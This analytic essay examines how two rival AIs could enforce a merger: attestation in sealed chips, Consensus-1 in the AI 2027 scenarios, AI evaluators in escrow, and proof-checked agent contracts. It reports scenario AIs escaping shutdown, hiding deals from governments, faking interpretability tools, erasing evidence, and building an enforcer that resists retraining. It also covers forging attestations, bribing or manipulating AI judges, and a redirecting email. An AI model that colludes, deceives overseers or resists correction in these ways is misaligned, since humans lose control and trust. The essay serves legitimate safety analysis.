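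A merger would put far more at stake. In the payoff example, B gains 40 by betraying A instead of keeping the agreement (t − m). If each unit is worth $1 billion, B could offer three providers up to $40 billion for A's keys. Under the original assumptions, each provider would need to risk losing about $290 billion to resist that offer. The punishment is also mostly lost future business, which is a weak threat if the customer offering the bribe is about to control much of the world's computing power.

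An inventor whose idea is too valuable for the hardware to protect in full can reveal only the part the hardware can protect, and both sides still gain. A and B could likewise pool $1 billion of machines and keep the rest, but that would be a joint venture rather than a merger. If they kept adding machines a billion dollars at a time, Walter's objection to disarming in stages would apply.

### Agents that make mistakes

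The model also covers agents that make mistakes. Suppose the best possible idea is worth 1, and the investor's agent aims for the right price but misses by a random amount of up to E in either direction. The inventor's agent refuses any offer that is too low, and the spending limit caps the investor's loss if the offer is too high. When the inventor's share is 60 percent, the investor still gains on average until E reaches 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a limit. These are large errors, since the average idea is worth only 0.5.

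Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the scheme could work even with the imperfect AI of early 2025. That is generous, since half of all deals fail in this version of the model because every underpayment ends in refusal. They also consider a case where E is twice the inventor's share. The investor then gains only if that share is below 6/11, which by the model's price formula means the idea must be worth less than a tenth as much without investment as with it.

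The spending limit does not carry over to a complete merger. An investor can limit its agent to $50 million, but A stakes everything it has and could lose all of it if its agent wrongly approves C's program.

Agents may also misjudge whether they are in sealed hardware. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play the inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment and 0.45 when it described a sealed one. A successful attestation check raised the average slightly, to 0.47, and a failed check cut it to 0.09. Every model revealed less after a failed check, but after a successful one, seven revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 71 percent.

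The agents in this test were not in sealed hardware, and the attestation results were made up. None of them could have known, because a language model learns about its surroundings only from the text it receives, and whoever runs the machine may have written that text. A and B should therefore have ordinary software check the signatures from outside before they send in anything valuable. The check is a calculation with a definite answer, so it does not need a language model's judgement.

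### What the chips could do by 2026

NVIDIA's H100 belongs to the first generation of AI chips sold with these protections. Its successors can seal a group of chips together and encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight B200 chips by running the same work with the protections on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed when running AI models. Standard software lost 30 to 40 percent, but better settings could avoid most of that loss. Training a model on all eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower.

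Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in the technology, but their comparison was well controlled. It leaves out startup and attestation time and covers only a single machine. The researchers expect sealed traffic between machines to be harder to handle, and C would presumably need many thousands of chips across several sites.

Startup time seems manageable. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that a sealed virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot, which is short compared with the hour in which A is vulnerable. Their system, Omega, runs many mutually distrustful agents in one sealed machine with an H100, checks each agent's actions against agreed rules and keeps a log that nobody can secretly edit. A and B could use something similar for their inspectors. Omega's security depends on the hardware working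 correctly, and it does not defend against physical attacks, attempts to shut it down, or side channels, which are clues such as timing that reveal what a program is doing.

The owner of the building also keeps much of the control. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that with NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, the host system still launches the sealed machines, assigns chips to them and manages the network that connects the chips. The customer can check that the protections are on but cannot make the owner keep the service running.

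In 2025 researchers with physical access defeated attestation on current server chips, and the makers responded that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. An ordinary cloud customer may be able to tolerate this, because the provider guards its buildings and has little to gain from any one customer's data. B would have a great deal to gain from A's keys, so the escrow program should not run on hardware that B can physically reach.

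### Chips that enforce an agreement

A sealed escrow program can keep keys safe, but it cannot control the data centres they open. If B breaks in and takes A's chips, B will be able to use them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that could enforce rules on their own use. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build such chips. A "guarantee processor" would check what the AI chip was doing against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. Manufacturers could build these parts into new chips or add them to existing ones. In April 2025 this was a proposal, with several technical options still open.

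For a merger, the rule might be that from noon the chips work only for C. B would then gain little by seizing A's data centres, and B's own chips would stop working for B too. As with good custody, a much weaker punishment would then deter betrayal. (The rival AIs in the Consensus-1 scenario build their own chips for a similar purpose.) The rule would not affect any ordinary chips that B had hidden, and it would make the enclosure a far more valuable target, since whoever broke it could gain control of every chip of that design.

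### When the parties can attack the cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

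The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether attestation is affected. If the chips' signatures turned out to be forgeable, B could run a fake escrow program on an ordinary computer, send A an attestation that passes verification, and read A's keys as they arrived.

Newer cryptography can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that in July, researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that NVIDIA's chips use to protect data in transit. Neither result affected systems in use.

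AIs that are good at mathematics might be able to break a guarantor that relies on cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government what they had found, but an AI planning a betrayal would keep its discovery secret. A secret way to forge attestations would be a hidden weapon of the kind described earlier, and A could not rely on inspecting B's machines to find it, because it might be only an idea. Even a small chance that B had such a method could make A refuse the merger, however well the escrow program was written.

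A and B could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. Current chips may not allow this, because the H100's identity key is fixed in its fuses. Shortening the deposit period would also help. If a weakness takes a month of computing to exploit for each new key, keys that exist for only an hour are fairly safe.

### The designer, the factory and the building

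NVIDIA designs the H100, signs its firmware, supplies the reference values for attestation and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. If NVIDIA approved firmware that secretly copied keys, the firmware would pass every attestation check. Most of the system is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together how the protections work from patents, talks and their own experiments. A and B could probably examine the system more thoroughly than human researchers can, but only if NVIDIA let them. Intel or AMD has similar power over the processor that runs the escrow program. NVIDIA would risk its whole business by cheating, which is worth much more than the $7.5 billion stake assumed for a cloud provider, though it would also gain more.

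The factory handles the secret that makes each chip unique. Anyone who kept a copy of that secret could imitate the chip on another computer, and A would see a valid certificate. A and B could choose chips at random from a large stock made before they began negotiating, so nobody could have prepared a particular chip for them. This would not help if the factory had kept copies of every chip's secret.

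Whoever controls the building controls the chip's power and network and can physically reach the chip. To guard against physical attacks, Stephenson and colleagues suggest "proof of cloud", evidence that a chip sits in a known provider's data centre. This again requires an institution much like the Bank of England, though it would only need to guard a room and keep the power on. If that chip held the only copy of the new keys, a fire in the building would lock A, B and C out of every data centre at once. The program would therefore need copies on chips in other buildings, each with its own guards.

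## Consensus-1: rival AIs in a scenario build their own enforcer

Even with sealed chips, A and B would depend on a chip designer, a factory and the guards of several buildings. They could avoid some of this dependence by building the enforcer themselves. Rival AIs do this in two published scenarios, where the enforcer is called Consensus-1. The scenarios are forecasters' stories about the next few years. They help in working out how such a design would operate and where it might fail, but they are not evidence that it would work.

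### A successor that both sides build

In 2008, Dai proposed that two AIs build a successor, with each checking it during construction. In a version discussed online in 2009, the AIs first bargain until they agree on the successor's program, and they shut down after transferring their resources to it.

One participant asked how this could work if neither AI could tell from the other's code whether it sincerely wanted to agree. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no general method can settle such questions for every program. Joint construction avoids this problem because A and B need to understand only C, which they can design to be easy to check.

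The participant also wanted a version precise enough to program, and the discussion produced a small game. A construction service takes a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program. Each player may transfer its resources to a machine, which then makes all of that player's later moves. The machines and any players who kept their resources then play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

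Suppose A and B submit the same program, which cooperates if both have transferred their resources and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 50 if both transfer. If B keeps its resources, the machine defects on A's behalf and B gets at most 40. B therefore does better by transferring, even though nobody outside the game threatens it.

The same discussions included a simpler rule for the successor, C. If only one of A and B transfers, C acts exactly as that one would. C carries out the compromise only if both transfer. A can then go first without losing anything, because C will look after A's interests as well as A could.

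If this worked, A and B would not need an outsider. They would verify C while building it, and C's program would remove the reward for holding back. But the participants acknowledged that they were assuming the necessary technology. The game's construction service is itself a perfect outsider, which builds exactly what it receives and favours nobody. Without it, A would have to detect anything B secretly added to C.

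The game also treats transfers as instant, so it leaves out the vulnerable period, when B can attack before C can defend A.

*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the 2025 online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar claim about AIs smarter than people. Such AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can read them, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. The essay argues that humans could not take part in these deals because they could not propose a trustworthy design of their own or recognise a proposal that would cheat them. It gives no method for the inspections. Its argument about humans would also apply to a weak AI that had to judge the work of a much stronger one.

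### The first Consensus-1

The name Consensus-1 comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario with two endings. Consensus-1 appears in both but has a different role in each.

In the "race" ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs have both developed goals their makers never intended. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop an arms race, and their AIs propose that a single successor replace them both. The AIs design the successor and its hardware together. The governments believe it will want both countries to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. The merger fully succeeds for the AIs, but the successor kills almost everyone in 2030.

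In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is not. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. Both continue to exist, and Consensus-1 enforces their agreement under cover of a public peace treaty. Factories make chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty, and the two countries install these chips at the same pace.

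Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why neither side would want to break the agreement halfway. If one side defects when 30 percent of the chips are new, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. It could hide some data centres, but its own new chips would help to find them.

To extend this example, suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and both have replaced a share x of it with new chips. A defector keeps its old chips, which amount to 100(1 − x) units. The new chips on both sides and the victim's old chips, 100(1 + x) units in total, oppose it.

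| Share replaced on both sides | Units with the defector | Units against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 |
| 90% | 10 | 190 |

The table suggests an answer to Walter's objection to disarming in stages, though computing power is only a rough measure of fighting strength. A rebel group becomes weaker when it hands in its rifles, but in this scenario each side's strength passes to an enforcer that will use it to defend whichever side keeps the agreement. Even if A replaced all its chips and B replaced none, the enforcer would have 100 units to defend A against B's 100.

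The early stages are more dangerous when the sides are unequal. At one point in the slowdown ending, the American company has five times the computing power of its Chinese rival. If B starts with 500 units and A with 100, B has more computing power than A and Consensus-1 combined until both sides have replaced 40 percent of their chips. A would need some other protection until then. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips first, which would make early defection less attractive.

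This assumes that Consensus-1 uses the new chips to defend the agreement. If B has secretly made Consensus-1 loyal to B, it uses them to fight for B instead, and the last two columns of the table swap. When the sides start equal and each has replaced 30 percent of its chips, A has 70 units against 130, and each further step makes A's position worse.

Kokotajlo and colleagues described building such an AI as impossible in 2025. They expect it to be easy once developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend, since an AI that can be made to follow a company's rules could also be made to follow a treaty. That may underestimate the difficulty, because a company has to convince only itself that its AI has the right goals, whereas A has to be convinced about an AI that B helped to design.

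### Three AIs divide space

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes from the group behind *AI 2027* and describes the handover to Consensus-1 in more detail. The story is set mostly in 2027 and 2028 and has three main AIs:

- Agent-4, built by an American company, has goals of its own. The United States orders its shutdown, but it escapes, and more than a dozen governments start using it.
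- Deep-2, China's leading AI, also has its own goals and is Agent-4's secret ally.
- Elara-3, which becomes the main American AI, is loyal to the United States.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 at first cooperate without an enforcer. They combine hundreds of thousands of their copies in one organisation, where each depends on the other and neither can seize power alone. This would not work with Elara-3, which is improving so fast that it could soon defeat them both.

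In December 2027 the allied AIs Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a deal that gives Deep-2 half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. The three AIs will design Consensus-1 to enforce the division, along with a public treaty that limits AI development. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, but the other two AIs tell their governments only about the treaty.

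Agent-4 and Deep-2 obtain three-quarters of space even though in November they had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They can ask for so much because they have prepared conventional and biological weapons, and Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause. A reliable enforcer helps them because Elara-3 would have less reason to give in to a threat if the same AIs could repeat it the following year.

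The three AIs do not fully merge, because they keep their separate goals and continue to exist. Consensus-1 is their guarantor, and the scenario's main author compares it to a government that stops neighbours from stealing from each other. It is easier to design than a successor that combines their values, since it needs only a record of who is entitled to what. But the parties can still break the agreement if Consensus-1 ever weakens, as the factions in Sudan broke theirs.

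### The year before the enforcer exists

Consensus-1 can enforce the deal only when it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run nothing else. Better ways of monitoring ordinary chips are not ready for worldwide use. The treaty therefore begins with measures that inspectors can check by looking:

- Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.
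- They cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI on them.
- Inspectors from several countries stay at the data centres that remain open.
- Intelligence agencies look for undeclared computing power, which they hope to have kept below 5 percent of the total.
- The United States runs a huge surveillance programme to stop Agent-4 from adding to its biological weapons.

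These measures disrupt the economy, and AI companies have to ration their services. After a few months, governments fit data centres with tamper-resistant devices that can confirm nobody is training an AI, and they let the operators reconnect the cables. The first chips for Consensus-1 arrive by spring 2028. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI progress replaces the ban.

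So the enforcer needs its own guarantor for most of a year, and in the scenario human governments fill that role. Their methods are more like the containers in Nepal than like attestation, since an inspector can see that a cable is missing without trusting a chip's signature. One weakness, as in Nepal, is that inspectors can check only what the parties have declared.

A side that hid computing power up to the 5 percent limit could go on training a stronger AI while its rivals made no progress. With 90 percent of computing power switched off, only about 10 percent remains in legal use, so the hidden 5 percent would be half as much as the rest of the world was openly running. The hidden chips could also still have their fast connections.

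The author chose to have the treaty survive the year largely because that version was easier to model. According to a footnote, the deal could plausibly have collapsed, followed by an attempted takeover and a world war, and it is hard to predict which outcome is more likely. The author also notes that the inspection measures work in the story only because people had invested in them beforehand.

### The same group's later plan

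AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), deals with the interim differently. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. The treaty is between governments, but they face a similar gap between promising restraint and being able to enforce it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes how the two countries would monitor each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

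Most data centres would keep running, so a side that hid the other 1.5 percent would have far less computing power than its rivals were openly using. The group calculates that such a side would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two countries would therefore have much more time than the AIs have in the earlier scenario, though their agreement might not last that long. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and treats the collapse of the two countries' agreement as the biggest risk of moving too slowly.

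*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, adds a way to undo progress if the deal fails. Each country would hold kill switches for the computing power its rival had built since signing. The countries could also build new data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

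For A and B, a kill switch would work like a bond held by the other party. If B defected, A could destroy what B had gained since the agreement began, leaving both roughly where they started. In the payoff example, t would fall from 90 to about 40. This assumes A's switch still works when A needs it. B would probably try to disable it first, as the extremists in Rwanda attacked the Belgian peacekeepers first.

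None of these measures would help much if a dangerous AI could run on a few hidden chips. In the discussion of the announcement of *AI 2040*, one commenter considered a variant in which both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence. The commenter asked how the deal could remain stable when either government could secretly run the algorithm.

### What a builder could hide

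By the end of 2028 in the scenario, the three AIs are fairly but not entirely certain that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1's goals. Even a small doubt could matter, since in the payoff example a 5 percent risk was enough to make an AI that did well alone refuse.

An honest mistake would be as likely to hurt one builder as another, but a builder could also plant a bias deliberately. Both scenarios show how a builder might hide one. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test, then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. B could deceive A in the same way if it supplied the tools for inspecting Consensus-1.

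In the 2026 scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for a week, using hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous. An AI that could mislead examiners about itself might also mislead them about something it had designed.

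Having three builders helps only if they are independent. Elara-3 would look for any bias that favoured Agent-4 or Deep-2, but those two are allies and might plant one together.

No builder has a reason to look for a bias against people outside the deal. Many world leaders in the scenario accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is. The Chinese government learns too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it, and it falls in the following decades.

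### Would unequal AIs make this deal?

In a published response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could reach such a deal. If Agent-5 is far more capable than its Chinese partner, the partner cannot tell whether Agent-5 is cheating in the design of their successor. Gatlen compares this to the economists' "lemons" problem, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer too little for the good ones. To make up for the risk of being cheated, the weaker AI might demand a share so large that Agent-5 would refuse.

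Gatlen also thinks an AI's values may be too entangled with the rest of its network for anyone to extract and combine them in time. He intuitively estimates a 90 percent chance that doing this for Agent-5 would take more than a year. This is a serious problem for the full merger in the race ending, but it matters less for an enforcer that only has to uphold a division of space.

Gatlen proposes a lottery as an alternative. Suppose a war would have a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving its partner in control. They could instead draw lots, with an 80 percent chance of Agent-5 winning and a 20 percent chance of its partner winning, and delete the loser. Each would double its chance of control, and they would not need to design a successor. But the loser could refuse to be deleted, and Gatlen points out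 that no stronger third party exists to enforce the result.

These figures also suggest that the weaker AI might accept substantial risk. Suppose a merger would give it 20 percent of what the two AIs control, while a war would give it a 10 percent chance of getting everything. It then gains on average by merging as long as the chance of being cheated is below 50 percent.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised other problems with the 2026 scenario. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can bargain with Elara-3 only if they prove that they have dangerous weapons, which they have been trying to hide. Other governments also have reason to be suspicious of the treaty. They do not know about Consensus-1, so they might wonder how anyone will enforce the terms and why the United States is giving up its lead.

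The authors have doubts too. Kokotajlo commented that the events seem a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises. The scenario's main author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. The author could not say whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination after taking the idea from *AI 2027*. Because one scenario borrowed the idea from the other, the two don't count as independent support for the design.

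*AI 2027* compares forecasting the strategy of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Real AIs might find a better arrangement, or a way to cheat, that the scenario does not include.

### An enforcer stronger than its builders

Consensus-1 has to be stronger than any of the parties, or the strongest party could ignore it. It also has to resist interference, or A or B could change Consensus-1's goals after the handover. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, its duty to enforce the treaty therefore takes precedence over all later orders and attempts to retrain it.

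The same protections would prevent the builders from correcting a mistake. If they discovered in 2029 that Consensus-1 had misunderstood the agreement, they would have to persuade it to change or fight a system running on most of the world's AI chips. People would be in an even weaker position. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog predicted that officials could not audit Consensus-1's decisions, only ratify them.

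In the race ending, Consensus-1 spends months winning people's trust, and most people conclude that its makers have solved the problem of controlling AI. International monitors watched America replace its old chips with the new ones. They could confirm that the right chips were in place, but they could not determine the goals of the AI running on them.

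## AI evaluators and proof checkers that release escrowed payments

Consensus-1 exists only in stories, but AI agents that buy services from one another already use a much simpler third party. The buyer locks money in a program, and another agent, called an evaluator, judges the work before the program pays the seller. A wrong verdict costs one side at most the money for that job, whereas A and B would risk everything they have in a merger.

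### One job, step by step

Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, runs the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes its four phases. Two agents negotiate and sign their terms, the payment and the work go into escrow, an evaluator assesses the work, and the escrow pays out or returns what it holds. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design as a standard for the Ethereum blockchain.

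Suppose a client agent will pay $100 for a translation. Under the draft standard, the job goes as follows:

1. The client creates a job in the escrow program. It describes the work, sets a deadline and names one evaluator.
2. The client and the provider, the agent that will do the translation, agree on the price. The client pays $100 into the program and cannot withdraw it alone before the deadline.
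3. The provider submits a reference to the finished translation, such as its digital fingerprint.
4. The evaluator approves the work and the program pays the provider, or the evaluator rejects it and the program refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The evaluator can be an AI agent, the client itself, or a program that checks something definite. Its verdict is final because the draft has no appeals procedure. IETF's *VCAP* (2026), a September draft for an internet standard, also uses a verifier's result to determine whether a payment is released or refunded.

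Crapis and colleagues publish sample code with their draft, and A and B would have to change it in at least three places. An evaluator that charges a fee receives it only when it approves the work. An administrator can replace the whole program while it holds other people's money. The evaluator can also approve a job after the deadline if nobody has yet claimed the refund, so A and B could not be sure at the deadline whether they would get their keys back.

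There is little good data on use. In early 2026 ACP ran only on Virtuals' platform and ERC-8183 had seen little deployment, according to Mao and colleagues. Virtuals reported 1.77 million completed jobs by February 2026, according to *The Machine as Buyer* (Vaughn, 2026), an article apparently written by an AI. The article notes that nobody has separated real purchases from testing. Virtuals also pays agents $1 million a month in incentives for earning revenue, which gives their owners a reason to stage jobs. RNWY, a small site that tracks AI agents, attributes 45 percent of ACP jobs to a single address. Some of this trade may have had no evaluator, since ERC-8183's proposers said they had seen over $3 million change hands between agents on the platform without escrow or verification.

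### Bribes, fake crowds and hidden owners

Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes. Mao and colleagues list several ways a job could end up with one. A provider can bribe the evaluator. An attacker can register many evaluators to improve the odds that a client picks one of them, or can insert its own evaluator into a job while the blockchain is still processing the assignment. One owner can also secretly control both the provider and the evaluator. B could do this by owning the evaluator through a company that A had never heard of.

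The draft suggests reputation as one protection and recommends ERC-8004, a public register of agents and reviews. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined that register on three blockchains up to May 2026. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake reviewers. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in a second survey, *SoK*, read 219 documents attached to Ethereum reviews and found no job identifier in any of them.

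*Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that even an honestly earned reputation makes an agent more tempting to exploit, because it attracts larger jobs. The paper also notes that the register does not necessarily tie an agent to a real person or company. An evaluator that had judged thousands of translations fairly might sell its verdict on A's data centres for enough money that it never needed another job.

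The other protection is a bond. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant proposed that evaluators deposit money, wait through a warm-up period and receive jobs by a weighted lottery, so that clients could not choose their own judge. Sun and colleagues worked out how large the deposits would have to be. If a payment needs several approvals, buying them does not pay as long as

bond per judge > gain from cheating / (approvals needed × chance that a false vote costs the judge its bond).

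In the payoff example, B gains 40 by betraying A. If three judges must approve and each false vote has a 50% chance of being punished, each judge has to post a bond of about 27. The three bonds total 80, twice what A or B owns while separate. If the chance of punishment is only 5%, each bond has to be about 267. The lower chance seems more realistic for a verdict on C's goals, because a judge could always claim an honest mistake.

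Heavy penalties for false approval could also make evaluators reject good work to be safe. The *ERC-8183* draft gives an uncertain evaluator few options. In one job discussed on its forum, an evaluator recorded that its confidence was insufficient but approved the work anyway, and a participant noted that it had no way to abstain.

### How often AI judges are wrong

Sun and colleagues tested 14 language models as evaluators. They took 120 answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with 24 answers at each rating. The 48 answers rated 3 or 4 counted as good enough to pay for. Each model then scored all the answers without seeing the human ratings. Four models from the Qwen family did as follows:

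| Model | Poor answers approved, out of 72 | Good answers not approved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The stricter models approved fewer poor answers but rejected more good ones. Even Qwen3.6 Plus would have paid for 22 percent of the poor answers. GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120, nearly always because it reached its text limit before finishing.

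Several of these models are small, and people disagree about what is helpful, so a stronger model given a clearer question should do better. But nobody wrote the poor answers to deceive a judge, whereas B might design a version of C to do that.

The researchers then passed the verdicts through a working copy of the ERC-8183 escrow. In all 3,840 settlements, the program did what the verdict required, whether or not the verdict was right. Small technical choices still changed who got paid. When the researchers let the program accept scores with extra text around them, 91 jobs that would have expired were instead paid or rejected. Of these, 67 were paid, including 40 with poor answers, and 24 were rejected.

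Adding judges gave limited protection against poor answers. Requiring approval from Gemma 4 E4B as well as Qwen3.5 9B reduced the number of poor answers approved from 19 to 17, and those two were blocked only because Gemma failed to return a usable score for them. Adding a third model and requiring all three to agree reduced the number to 13, but letting a majority of the three decide raised it to 34. Across majority panels of one, three, five and seven models, the median was 44 or 45 poor answers approved out of 72, partly because most of the models available for those panels were already lenient individually.

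Judges also add less when they make the same mistakes, as models trained on similar data may do. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, Sun and colleagues calculate that n judges are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75, and no panel is worth more than two. Suppose each judge is wrong 10 percent of the time. A panel with that correlation can then be wrong at least 5 percent of the time however many judges it has, for instance if half of all cases lead every judge to the same answer. If A does well alone (s = 48), it can accept a risk of only 4 percent, so it would refuse.

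### Whether an AI judge would be neutral

An AI judge can favour one side without being bribed, because language models used as judges tend to rate their own output too highly. If the judge and B were built on the same model, the judge might rate B's design for C higher because it resembled the judge's own output. A and B would therefore both have reason to choose a judge from an unrelated developer, but few such developers might be able to build one that could understand C.

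B could also try to persuade the judge to rule in its favor. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which the wording of a listing or offer influenced what AI agents bought or agreed to pay. If A and B agree on a model to act as judge and each receives a copy to inspect, B can test arguments on its copy until one works. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but then A could not check whether B had tampered with it. A and B could reduce the problem by limiting what evidence the judge sees and recording its first answer as final.

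An AI judge still has two advantages over a human arbitrator. It could reach a verdict within the hour when A is vulnerable, while a human panel would barely have begun to read C's program. It is also cheap to run repeatedly, so before relying on it, A and B could show it thousands of sample successors, some with hidden betrayals, and count its mistakes.

An AI evaluator running inside sealed hardware could examine both sides' secrets and then be erased. It would have no future business to lose, so whoever supplied it would have to post the bond and answer for its verdict.

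### Replacing the verdict with a proof

Some work does not need a judge because a program can check it. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with the ERC-8183 escrow and a task with one right answer, computing the digital fingerprints of documents. They made the evaluator misbehave in various ways. When the evaluator alone decided, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. Adding an automatic check prevented payment for any wrong submission, but the escrow still paid for only 8 correct ones because the evaluator could decline to run the check. Once the provider could run it too, the escrow paid for all 16 correct submissions and none of the wrong ones.

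Ciliberto and colleagues extend this idea from a finished product to everything an agent does along the way. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The contract has three rules that must hold at every moment:

- Total commitments, including fees, stay within €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel booked has a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

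A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee in escrow. The agency's agent runs inside it and can act on the outside world only through a fixed list of tools. Each time it wants to use one, it must supply a proof that the rules will still hold, whatever happens next. If C(s) means that the rules hold in state s, the agent has to prove that

C(s′) holds for every state s′ that the action could lead to.

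For example, after spending €900 on one hotel, the agent could not make a booking that might cost €1,150 with fees, because the total could reach €2,050.

The agent in the example is dishonest. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. Asking again returns the same 5 because the first answer is on record. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The agent also tries to collect the €300 before the visa arrives, but it can collect only once it proves that the visa and all three nights are in place. The family cannot then withhold the money. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

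Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the rules hold throughout such a contract for any agent, including a malicious one, if certain assumptions about the system are true. The Airlock only has to check proofs; it does not have to detect the commission or the fraudulent email. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a small program can enforce the rules on a much more capable agent. This is an advantage for a merger, because an arbitrator that has to understand A and B might need far more computing power than either.

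The system still relies on several assumptions. The proof checker and the Airlock must work correctly, and the agent must have no way out except through the Airlock. The tool descriptions must also be accurate. If a hotel charges more than its stated maximum, the family can exceed its budget even though every proof was valid. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both sides chose in advance, and a hotel could write its description to impress that model. The contract might also leave something out. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a trip that meets every rule but has a flight and a hotel on different dates.

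They did not test how well the system works in practice, and an agent that can't find a proof in time can't act. But AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that language models can now find formal proofs on a large scale, and cite a 2026 project that used one to develop a substantial proof of correctness for a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. An escrow program for two sets of keys would be small by comparison, so A and B could reasonably demand a proof that it releases both sets or neither.

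### Why nobody can yet prove that C has the agreed goals

A computer can check a proof only if someone has written down exactly what it is meant to prove. The travel contract refers to amounts spent, addresses and bookings, which are all entries in a record. A proof about a compiler concerns whether the translated program behaves the same as the original, and "behaves the same" also has a precise definition.

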